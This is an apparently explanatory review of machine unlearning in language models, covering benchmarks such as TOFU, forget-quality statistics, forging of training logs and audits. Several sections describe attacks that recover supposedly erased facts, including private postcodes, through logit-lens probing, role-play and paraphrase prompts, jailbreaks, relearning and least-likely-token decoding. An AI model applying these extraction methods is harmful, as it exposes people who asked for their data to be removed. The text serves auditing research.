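Pr[A(D∖S) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) is in R] + δ

D is the full training data and S is the forget set, so D∖S is the retain set. A is the training procedure, and U is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model A(D) and may use all the data. Pr is the probability over the random choices in both procedures. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference.

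Suppose R contains all the models that complete a certain phone number. If 1 per cent of retrained models and 2 per cent of unlearned models do so, and δ is zero, then e^ε must be at least 2, so ε must be at least 0.69. If no retrained model completes the number but 2 per cent of unlearned models still do, δ must be at least 0.02 however large ε is, because any multiple of zero is zero. When ε and δ are both zero, the retrained and unlearned models have identical distributions. This is exact unlearning, which sharded training achieves.

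Two models can have similar weights without meeting this condition. Zhao and colleagues trained digit-reading networks and found that methods that produced similar weights could still lead to very different outputs.

The definition comes from differential privacy and can be tested by giving an attacker a model and asking whether it was produced by unlearning or retraining. If the attacker wrongly classifies 10 per cent of each kind, then with δ at zero, ε must be at least log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. An attacker who guesses is wrong half the time, which gives log(0.5/0.5), or zero. But an attacker may fail because the decision rule is poor, so the competition's organisers tried many rules and kept the most successful. They did this separately for each forgotten face, because two methods with the same overall ε can treat individual examples very differently.

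*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that the definition can be stricter than necessary, even in toy examples, because it protects against the best-informed attacker imaginable.

For language models, the immediate obstacle was the amount of compute required. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *TOFU* that the competition's guidelines involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model. Meta spent 184,000 GPU-hours pretraining Llama-2-7B, so retraining 500 copies would take 92 million GPU-hours.

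### Two hundred invented authors

For TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In a trial with 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". The researchers therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, and drew title words from a list of real books.

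They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on the 4,000 question-answer pairs. They compared the models' answers with the reference answers using ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference wording that reappears in the same order. Llama's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98.

The authors are fictional, so the models could not have learned anything about them in pretraining. A researcher can get a retrained model by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the forgotten authors. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two GPUs.

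The benchmark has three tasks, in which a model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. These forget sets are 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the data, or 40, 200 and 400 questions. The remaining authors are the retain set. A method's compute may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, so it can't retrain on the whole retain set.

The setting imitates the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, the kind of person Maini and colleagues expect to use the right to erasure. It leaves out the problem of finding the forget set and tests only what a model learned in a brief final stage of training.

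### From truth ratios to forget quality

A model can stop giving a correct answer and still consider it far more likely than a false one. The truth ratio is meant to detect this:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

The average covers five wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote in the same form as the right one. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long answers don't count as unlikely just because they are long. The right answer is a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training set.

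One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. If a model gives the paraphrase of that fact a probability of 0.5 per token, and gives wrong answers, such as that she writes romance, an average of 0.1, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.2. A model that had never seen her name might give 0.3 to both, for a ratio of 1.

To score forgetting, Maini and colleagues calculate the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. They compare the two collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test calculates the share of ratios at or below each value x in both collections, and D is the largest gap between the two shares at any x.

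In an example with five questions, the unlearned model's ratios are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, and the retrained model's are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3.

| x | Unlearned, share up to x | Retrained, share up to x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Here D is 0.6. With n ratios from one model and m from the other, the formula in the paper gives

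p = 2e^(−2D²nm/(n+m))

For five questions, the p-value is 0.33. This value, called the forget quality, is roughly the chance of a gap this large if both collections came from the same distribution, so a low value means that the models differ. The conventional threshold is 0.05, so 0.33 passes.

The unlearned model in this example probably still remembers something, since its ratios are mostly much lower, but five questions are too few to establish that. With 40 questions, the same gap of 0.6 would give a p-value of about one in a million. A high p-value therefore means only that the test found no clear difference, which is more likely when there are fewer questions.

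Before any unlearning, the fine-tuned Llama had a forget quality of 0.0005 on the 1 per cent task and about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10 per cent task. If each test used every question in its forget set, these p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.46 and 0.33, so the model was closer to its retrained counterpart on the 10 per cent task, despite the far lower p-value. P-values from different tasks are therefore not comparable.

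The two models could still differ even if their collections of ratios matched perfectly. The test ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so a model could remember one author and be unusually ignorant about another, and the two errors could cancel. It also compares a single unlearned model with a single retrained one, whereas the formal standard compares distributions. A broken model that gives nearly zero probability to both right and wrong answers can have the same ratios as a retrained model. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would score well on forget quality but fail the (ε, δ) definition for any reasonable values of ε and δ.

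A low p-value doesn't prove that a model remembers the data. The pretrained Llama had never seen any of the 200 authors, yet its p-value against the retrained model was 0.003 on the 10 per cent task and 0.03 on the 5 per cent task. Maini and colleagues describe the pretrained and retrained models as indistinguishable, but both values fall below the usual threshold. They are probably low because the retrained model had learned from the other authors what such answers look like.

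The benchmark uses a separate utility score to detect broken models. It combines three measures (the probability of the right answer, ROUGE-L and a rescaled truth ratio) on three sets of questions, which cover the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. If eight results are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31.

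### How the first methods did

Maini and colleagues tested four methods, each for five passes over the forget set.

| Method | On the forgotten authors | On the retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | raise the loss on the true answers | nothing |
| Gradient difference | raise the loss on the true answers | lower the loss on the true answers |
| KL minimisation | raise the loss on the true answers | keep predictions close to the original model's |
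| Preference optimisation | lower the loss on replies such as "I'm not sure" | lower the loss on the true answers |

The last method's name is somewhat misleading, because the researchers found direct preference optimisation unstable and switched to ordinary training on about a hundred ways of saying "I don't know".

None of the four methods worked. When they were used to make Llama forget two authors, its utility barely changed, but forget quality never rose above 0.01. For Phi, forget quality stayed below 0.001. With 40 questions in batches of 32, five passes amount to at most ten updates, which is little training. But forget quality for Phi didn't reach 0.05 after ten passes either.

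On the larger tasks, some models, including ones trained with gradient ascent, reached high forget quality, but by then they were unusable, so their high p-values meant little. After two passes of KL minimisation, Llama answered a question about an author's plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running".

Training on the retain set helped, and gradient difference did better than plain ascent. But with gradient difference and preference optimisation, utility fell steeply while forget quality improved, then recovered as forget quality dropped again. Unlearning also did more damage to subjects closer to the forgotten one. When Llama unlearned ten authors by gradient difference, its answers about the retained authors deteriorated most and its answers about real authors less, while its general knowledge stayed almost the same.

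Negative preference optimisation later passed the forget quality test on the 10 per cent task. The test does not measure whether the forgotten facts can still be recovered.

### Passing with a filter

Some tests of unlearning are also easy to pass without any training. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* tested short instructions and simple filters on three benchmarks. On TOFU, a one-line instruction to forget the authors had no effect on the answers. Filters that checked each answer before releasing it did much better. The table shows results for the tasks with 2, 10 and 20 forgotten authors.

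| Filter | Forgotten questions refused (%) | Retained questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the authors' names | 100 / 94 / 92 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| GPT-4 | 95 / 97.5 / 92.2 | 99.8 / 99.6 / 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5 / 99.5 / 92.5 | 75.3 / 9.9 / 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97 / 99 / 97 | 99 / 99 / 93 |

A simple name search beat nearly every other method because almost every TOFU question is about one author and includes the author's name, which makes these questions easier to recognise than most real requests.

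These figures are counts of refusals and correct answers, not forget quality scores. The researchers say their filters would fail the forget quality test. For the name search, the truth ratio often can't be calculated, because most of the paraphrased correct answers contain the author's name. The filter gives those answers a probability of zero, so the formula divides by zero.

Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Telling Llama-2-7B to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter halved its familiarity score, a smaller drop than 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's training produced. The same instruction worked better on GPT-4 than their training had on Llama, though GPT-4 is a far stronger model. The instruction also lowered Llama's score on HellaSwag, a test with four options, from 0.577 to 0.189, which is worse than guessing. On WMDP, a filter lowered Zephyr's biology score only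 to 47.5 per cent, compared with 31.2 for RMU, but it preserved more of the virology score, which was 48.2 per cent with the filter and 25.9 with RMU.

A test based only on answers therefore can't distinguish training from filtering. Showing that a training method does more than a filter requires a test that the filter fails.

Forget quality compares a system with a model retrained without the data, but filters fail this test partly for an irrelevant reason. A retrained model would guess at an unknown author's genre, so a system that declines to answer looks different from it. *Guardrail Baselines* points out that ordinary users have no retrained model to compare with, so a strict comparison may reject methods that would protect people well.

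### The same weights from different data

Even a perfect match with a retrained model would not satisfy Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They argue that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it has unlearned an example, because training with and without the example can lead to the same weights. Their argument runs as follows:

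1. Gradient descent moves the weights by the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. Two examples with gradients 1 and 5 move a weight exactly as far as two with gradients 2 and 4.
2. Suppose a company keeps a log of its training, with the weights before each step and the batch it used. When a person withdraws the example with gradient 5, the company goes through the steps that used it and looks for substitute batches that lead to almost the same weights.
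3. It writes the substitutes into the log. An auditor who recomputes every step finds only tiny errors, like those that different hardware produces.
4. The log now describes a way to reach the final weights without the example. By a standard that looks only at weights, the company has unlearned the example without changing the model.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on single training steps of a small network that reads handwritten digits. For batches of 1,000 images, they drew substitute batches at random and kept the best, which gave weights about 10⁻⁶ away from the real ones. When they drew substitutes from just 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the weights still came within 10⁻⁴. Large batches are easier to forge because the variance of a batch's average falls in proportion to the batch's size. They prove that with large enough batches drawn from the same source,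 forging succeeds with near certainty at any tolerance above zero.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level", so an auditor has to verify which procedure the company carried out. Exact methods need this check too, since a company could forge the log of a retraining run that never took place.

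The (ε, δ) definition survives this objection because it concerns training procedures, not single models. The forged log shows that training without the example could have produced these weights, but the definition depends on how often it would. Ordinary random sampling would almost never pick the substitute batches in the required order. Thudi and colleagues try to extend the argument to distributions by letting the forger choose batches with whatever probabilities reproduce the original distribution of models. But this changes the training procedure A, which the definition holds fixed, and they propose restricting the training process to rule out such cases. Their argument therefore doesn't refute the definition, but it does show that unlearning can't be certified from a single finished model's weights or log.

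How easily a company could forge a whole log is less clear. Forging is probably easier for handwritten digits, thousands of which resemble one another, than for a rare phone number, because few other examples would push a model's weights in the same direction. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites findings that forging is difficult and detectable, and gives a bound on how much of the space of possible data could serve as a forgery. For a tolerance t, the bound is t^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the gradients. If t is 0.0001 and d − r is 20, the bound is 10⁻⁴⁰. A bound this small makes accidental forgeries very unlikely, but a dishonest company would search for them deliberately.

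Verifying the procedure is possible in principle. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove, without revealing the data, that it performed a computation. It is also designed to resist forging. Thudi and colleagues warn that proof of a computation is not quite enough, because a company could find the substitute batches first and then actually train on them. An auditor would also need to know where the data came from. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" and proposes a condition on the model's outputs that statisticians can test directly.

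Researchers can also test a procedure by running it many times. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) did this with image and Shakespeare data in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. In each run, they trained on a random half of a pool of candidate batches, then unlearned that half. The other half was never used in training. An auditor who knew the starting weights and the order of the data had to guess from the finished model which batches had been unlearned and which had never been used. More correct guesses raise the lower bound on ε.

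For two methods with mathematical guarantees, the audit found only very small lower bounds on ε. For methods without guarantees, including gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, the bounds often exceeded 50 to 60. An ε of 50 means that some outcome can be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely under one procedure as under the other. A large bound refutes the claim that a method comes close to retraining, but a small one doesn't prove that the method works, since a better auditor might find a larger difference. The main audit sets δ to zero, which is stricter than many guarantees. Like the competition, it relies on repeated training runs that would take too much compute for large language models.

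### When the order of training matters

Holding the training procedure fixed also means keeping the training data in the same order. Developers train language models in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training, and someone who receives only the finished weights may not know the order. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes the retraining standard impossible to meet for methods that use only gradients from the forget set.

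They measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their predictions, and count an unlearned model as equivalent to the retrained one if the distance is within a tolerance. Their proof for linear models uses the fact that training in a different order produces a slightly different model. Gradient ascent magnifies the difference until no single retrained model can be close to both unlearned models. Suppose two models, each with a single weight, predict 2.000 and 2.010 for a forget example whose correct value is 2.005. Gradient ascent pushes each prediction away from the correct value, so the first falls and the second rises. If each step increases the error by a tenth, the predictions after 50 steps are about 1.42 and 2.59.

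In the language model experiments, the results also depended on training order with negative preference optimisation, even though its braking makes it gentler than gradient ascent. The mathematical accuracy of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model rose by about 3 percentage points in two of the four training orders and fell by 23.5 points in another.

Yu and colleagues summarize the result as showing that no method can combine three properties: equivalence to retraining, use of the forget set alone, and independence from the training history.

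A developer can respond by giving up one of the other two. The theorem does not cover methods that train on a retain set, prepare for deletion during the original training or come with formal guarantees. The developer who trained a model also knows its history, and the (ε, δ) definition lets the unlearning procedure depend on that history, so the same procedure does not have to work for every possible order.

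Retraining in two different orders would also produce two different models, so each order arguably needs its own retrained model as the target. This might account for the divergence between unlearned models after a short run of gradient ascent, but not after a long one, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating. The experiments show divergence within a few steps, but Yu and colleagues did not build retrained models for comparison, so it is unknown how much of that divergence correct unlearning would also produce.

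The order effect limits what a developer can learn from TOFU. Models in TOFU unlearn the fictional authors immediately after learning them, and Yu and colleagues nearly always found unlearning slowest in that order. A company that receives an erasure request after several further stages of training might find the same method faster and more destructive.

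## Whether unlearned information is gone or only hidden

Suppose a model correctly answers that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, and a developer makes it unlearn the year. A researcher can then check whether the model still gives the year when asked, whether a program can read the year from the model's activations, and whether it comes back after brief training on other facts. A model can appear to have forgotten the year on one check but not on another.

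Asking the model for the year is an output test. If it answers correctly with "1948" and could not have guessed, it still has the information. A wrong answer such as "1951" is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because the model might still give the right year if the question were reworded or asked again.

A probe reads a model's activations, so it can find an answer, such as a year, that the model has computed but not output. It can't search the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, even though jailbreaks can still extract the answers from those models.

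A relearning test changes the model's weights through further training, so it can bring back facts that no prompt or probe has reached. But that training can also teach the model facts it no longer stored. If a researcher trains the model on a sentence that gives the WHO's founding year and the model then answers correctly, nobody can tell whether the year was still stored. Counting the training steps helps only if the researcher can compare the count with that of a model that never knew the year. If the year returns after 50 steps, the comparison model might need 60 steps or 600.

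| Test | If the fact appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | the model still has it, unless it guessed | these prompts did not bring it out |
| Probe the activations | the model still computes it for this prompt | it may be in the weights but out of reach |
| Retrain briefly, then ask | it was stored, or the retraining taught it | this retraining did not bring it out |

### Answers that vanish in the last layers

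Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tried to recover single facts they had deleted from GPT-J by model editing, which changes a small part of the weights to alter the answer to one question. The editing method ROME changes one layer, and MEMIT changes three. The standard edit trained the model to reply "dummy" in place of the right answer. This edit worked by the usual measures, and with ROME the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on unrelated facts.

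Patil and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the deleted answers. A model turns the activations of its last layer into logits by multiplying them by a fixed matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if the calculation stopped there. A deleted answer such as "Spain" often ranked high in the middle layers and dropped out by the end. As candidates, they collected either the top tokens from several layers or the tokens whose probabilities rose and fell most from one layer to the next. In another attack, which needed no access to the weights, they asked the question in many different wordings and collected the answers.

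An attack counted as successful if the right answer was among 20 candidates. A list that short is still useful to an attacker, since a thief can try 20 passwords and a harasser can write to 20 email addresses. Someone who had asked for their work address to be deleted would probably not be satisfied if the model could still narrow it down to 20.

After GPT-J was edited with ROME, reading its middle layers recovered the answers to 38 per cent of 587 facts it had known, and rephrasing the question recovered 29 per cent. The best attack still succeeded 18 per cent of the time when allowed only one candidate answer. With MEMIT and another set of questions, the success rate reached 89 per cent. Some of these hits may be luck, since a list of 20 languages will often include a person's native language even if the model knows nothing about that person.

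Editing a model to give a specific false answer could do very little to hide the true one. On the 587 facts, the edited models gave the false answer, but the true one was among the candidates from the middle layers 99 per cent of the time.

Patil and colleagues then changed the edit so that it also flattened the predictions at the middle layers. This reduced the success rate of the attacks on activations to about 2 per cent, but rephrasing still worked 28 per cent of the time. Adding paraphrases to the edit protected the model only against those exact paraphrases. Stronger edits resisted rephrasing but lowered accuracy on related facts by 27.8 percentage points. When a developer has trained a model to defeat a particular probe, a negative result from that probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

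### More pressure on the Harry Potter model

In February 2024, Lynch and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier papers on removing knowledge from language models. None had tried jailbreak prompts, two had looked for knowledge in the activations, and one had tested retraining. Lynch and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on the model from which Eldan and Russinovich had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter.

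Two jailbreak prompts modestly raised the unlearned model's familiarity score, as did including the first few lines of the first novel or a summary of the story in the prompt. Retraining had a larger effect. After training on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, the unlearned model scored close to the original Llama, though the original still scored higher when given the same training.

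The retraining result is hard to interpret. Eight thousand sentences from the novels contain the names of most of the main characters, and the familiarity score rises when a model uses such names. A model that had never been trained on the books would also have improved after training on these sentences, and Lynch and colleagues had no such model to compare with.

Their probes avoid that problem because they don't change the model's weights. On easy questions with two possible answers, a probe found the right answer in the unlearned model's activations as often as in the original's. This shows that the training changed the model's output more than its internal computation. It doesn't show that passages from the novels survived, since a model trained only on reviews and film news could also tell right answers from wrong ones on easy questions. The unlearning also reduced the model's familiarity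 with some subjects that nobody meant to remove, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

### Retraining on some facts to test others

In October 2024 Deeb and Roger published a relearning test designed to rule out new teaching. They began with a strict definition of removal. If the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the original model would have learned a different year and had slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the year only if that difference is gone afterwards, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

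I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the weights before unlearning and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, even someone who could analyse the weights perfectly would learn nothing about the year. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Nobody can rerun history to measure this directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

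1. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They make the model unlearn all of them.
3. They retrain the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth.

Reteaching a model that the WHO was founded in 1948 gives it no information about the year of the Chernobyl accident. If the model then gets the Chernobyl year right, that year must still have been in its weights, and the retraining only undid a general tendency to get such questions wrong.

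The experiments used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU exam questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge with overlapping questions removed. Each retraining used 628 questions and each test used 157. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The models were trained to unlearn facts written as plain sentences and then tested with multiple-choice questions, to check that they had lost the facts and not just one way of stating them.

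They report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Among models that had kept nearly all their accuracy on other material, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method and every set of pretraining facts. Guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original model scores 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of about 53 per cent after recovery. On four-option questions, correcting these scores for guessing gives 47 per cent of answers known before unlearning and 37 per cent after recovery, so about four fifths of the knowledge has come back.

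Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, which is chance level, but retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the dates. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The results were different for facts learned late. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people in an extra round of training and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. As a check, they took a model that had never learned any of the birth years and trained it on four fifths of them, and it scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest. If the original model scored 95 per cent, that would be a recovery rate of 33 per cent, so the two methods other than RMU may have removed nearly everything.

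A method that succeeds on benchmarks such as TOFU, in which models learn invented facts just before unlearning them, may fail on facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that recent fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one set of invented facts.

To check whether their test would detect information known to remain in a model, they built one with hidden facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on birth years, then froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half. Freezing kept the facts in the first half intact, but accuracy still fell from 98 to 35 per cent. Retraining on other birth years raised it to 83 per cent.

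A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the information is gone. If a method hid each fact in its own way, in a different part of the model, training the model on some of the facts would not bring back the others. The test also doesn't work for a capability such as writing code, because nobody can divide it into independent parts, train on some and test the rest.

Overlap between questions also makes newer relearning results harder to interpret. Das and Roy measured how quickly unlearned models recovered after training on 100 WMDP biology questions. Deeb and Roger had considered the original WMDP unsuitable for relearning tests because several questions draw on the same information and others test skills rather than knowledge. Part of the measured recovery could therefore be new learning. The comparison between unlearning methods is more reliable, since every model received the same training.

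### Recovery by prompting alone

The 88 per cent figure describes three methods tested on 2024 models. Later research has covered newer methods and paid more attention to recovering information without retraining. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues object that retraining produces a new model, so it may not reveal what the unlearned one contained. They instead changed only the prompt and always took the most probable next token.

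The method starts by finding which words in a question the answer depends on. It removes one word at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. When unlearning succeeded, the model usually depended on different words than before. One model had correctly answered that nurses in Scotland accepted a pay rise of 6.5 per cent. After unlearning, it answered 7 per cent and relied less on words such as "rise" and "Scotland".

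Zhang and colleagues then added a short instruction to focus on the original key words. Averaged over six unlearning methods, the success rate was 51.2 per cent on questions about news, compared with 33.8 per cent in the baseline condition, and 30.7 per cent on questions about Harry Potter, compared with 15.3 per cent. The rate varied widely between methods, and was only 9.5 per cent for RMU on news.

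The test uses the original model and the right answer to find the key words, an advantage that an ordinary user lacks. It also tries several combinations of those words, and on the four-option WMDP questions a few extra attempts will often reach the right letter by chance. But the prompts don't contain the answers to the open questions, so a model that gives a specific figure from a news story probably still had that information.

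Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that current methods either leave the knowledge recoverable or penalise so many ordinary words that the model's general performance collapses. Their experiments show that six methods have this problem, but they don't establish that every possible method must.

### High forget quality and high recovery

A newer study put the conflict between benchmark scores and recovery into numbers. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a collaboration between the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested six unlearning methods on a Llama model with three billion weights that had learned TOFU's 200 invented authors. They described the work on the Microsoft Research blog in November 2026, in a post titled *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

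Gupta and colleagues tried to recover information only from models unlearned with the four methods that change the weights: NPO, its variant SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which adds training on plausible alternative answers. They left out two methods that alter only the model's input, because these reached a forget quality of no more than 0.01 when the model had to forget 20 authors. A high forget quality means that the test found no clear difference from a model never trained on the authors.

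| Method | Forget quality for 2 / 10 / 20 authors | Recovery rate for 2 authors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 / 0.965 / 0.942 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 / 0.924 / 0.984 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 / 0.988 / 0.994 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 / 0.466 / 0.581 | 84.3 |
| No unlearning | n/a | 87.5 |

The test for recovery used another language model to write eight kinds of prompts, including role-play, claims of authority, rephrased questions and text for the unlearned model to complete. If a prompt failed, the program revised it and tried again. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

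By this measure, NPO lowered recovery by less than 15 percentage points and RMU by about three. Some of the recovered answers are hard to explain as guesses. The AltPO model output the name of the literary prize one author had won, in the exact words of the training data. The NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's artist father and sociologist mother had influenced his writing.

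But the recovery rates don't mean that the models revealed three quarters of the facts. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten answers, and the judge was right about seven. In one error, a model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored this answer 0.739. In another, the model answered correctly but received 0.190, just too low to count.

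Other answers are easy to guess. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Al-Kuwaiti, but the name itself suggests that answer. The test also covered only 40 questions about two authors.

The recovery test by Gupta and colleagues lacks the control it most needs, a model trained only on the other 198 authors and asked the same questions. If that model scored 10 per cent, the recovery rates would be strong evidence that the information had survived, but a score of 60 per cent would mean that most of the apparent recovery came from guesses and a lenient judge. Without this control, the verbatim answers are better evidence than the percentages.

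When the questions were translated into seven languages, only 2.95 per cent of answers passed the threshold for leakage, with German highest at 10 per cent and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese at zero. The three answers in Russian that Schwarzschild and colleagues got from the Harry Potter model may therefore not be typical of other unlearned models. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing the 2.95 per cent figure directly with the others, because they measured shared wording instead of using the judge. That measure could also miss a correct answer in another script.

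### How unlearned answers stay in the weights

Private details such as postcodes make a cleaner test because they are almost impossible to guess and a reader can check them exactly. Hu and colleagues invented 400 people and gave each a birth year, a blood type, a social insurance number and a Canadian postcode. They trained a model on 6,400 questions and answers about them, then applied five unlearning methods to some of the information.

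After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. Hu and colleagues then limited the next token to letters and digits and picked the least likely one at each step. This recovered up to 97 per cent of the forgotten postcodes.

An answer unlearned through gradient ascent can be recovered because ascent pushes it to the bottom of the model's ranking. For example, a model that had never seen the postcode A1N5W3 would have no reason to treat "5" differently from other digits in the fourth position, and might give each digit a probability of about 10 per cent. After ascent, "5" might have a probability of one in a trillion, while every other digit remains far more likely. An auditor who knows how the developer did the unlearning can see which digit the training pushed down.

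Recovering a postcode this way doesn't prove that the original memory survived, because gradient ascent would push the postcode to the bottom of the model's ranking even if the model had never learned it. The unlearning itself may have written the postcode into the weights in a new form. This makes little difference to the person who lives there, since the postcode can be recovered either way. The postcode also still counts as present under Deeb and Roger's definition, because a different postcode would have led to different weights.

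The failure of one attack is weak evidence that another will fail. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision had restored forgotten knowledge in earlier experiments, but it recovered little of the private information that Hu and colleagues tested. A simpler attack, picking the least likely characters, worked much better.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined how unlearning changes individual neurons, the units inside a layer that each add a fixed pattern to the activations. Working in a research programme at Anthropic, they studied publicly released models that other researchers had trained to forget the computer security part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge.

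The numbers appear in 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study. Some unlearned models scored close to 25 per cent when they had to choose a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

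They found two main ways in which the models hid answers. With gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the answer seemed to form partway through the calculation and then be overridden near the end, much as Patil and colleagues had seen in edited models three years earlier. These methods multiplied the activity of some neurons that respond to all text by 3 to 50. In other models, text about computer security triggered a disruption of the whole calculation. The methods with the most convincing multiple-choice scores were of this second type.

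For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed from the activations the single direction along which unlearning had shifted them on computer security questions. The correct answer then ranked first on 72–84 per cent of the questions, compared with 32–47 per cent before. This is stronger evidence that the information was only hidden than recovery by retraining, because removing one direction shared by all the questions can hardly teach a model hundreds of answers. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state also brought some correct answers back to first place.

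Neither the letters nor the probabilities can show whether the knowledge is gone from the nine models that did not rank the correct answers first, or is only better hidden.

### When users cannot change the weights

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing information, and that making it sufficiently hard to reach could be enough. Their recovery rate of 88 per cent comes from an attack that users can't carry out if a company keeps its model's weights private.

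Those users can still write prompts, which is all that paraphrasing and role-play require, and the company can't try every prompt in advance. RMU held up well against many automated attacks, but people later got past it with prompts they wrote by hand. This is partly why Deeb and Roger prefer removal as a goal.

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs some idea of how easily the forgotten material will return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) treats this as a forecasting problem. It examines 398 released models that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors by eight methods, and retrains some of them to study recovery. It also trains some models to suppress the signs its audit relies on, since a developer under pressure to pass an audit might do the same.

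## What later research kept from the early methods and what it changed

Most of the unlearned models that researchers have audited were made in the same way. A developer took a finished model and a given forget set, briefly fine-tuned the model to forget that set, and accepted some loss of utility. Between October 2022 and October 2023, three groups developed versions of this procedure for language models, each for a different purpose.

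### Three claims to be first

Jang and colleagues wanted to honour requests to erase private data. They believed they were the first to explore "unlearning a specific sequence of tokens" in a language model. They doubted that developers could simply remove private data before training, because what counts as private depends on context and no filter can reliably recognise it.

A year later Eldan and Russinovich, who were concerned with copyright, claimed that theirs was "the first paper to present an effective technique for unlearning in generative language models". They credited Jang and colleagues with a technique that addresses privacy risks "in certain settings", but reported that reversing the loss had not worked well on the Harry Potter novels. Their claim to be first therefore depends on the word "effective", and later audits of their Harry Potter model put its effectiveness in doubt.

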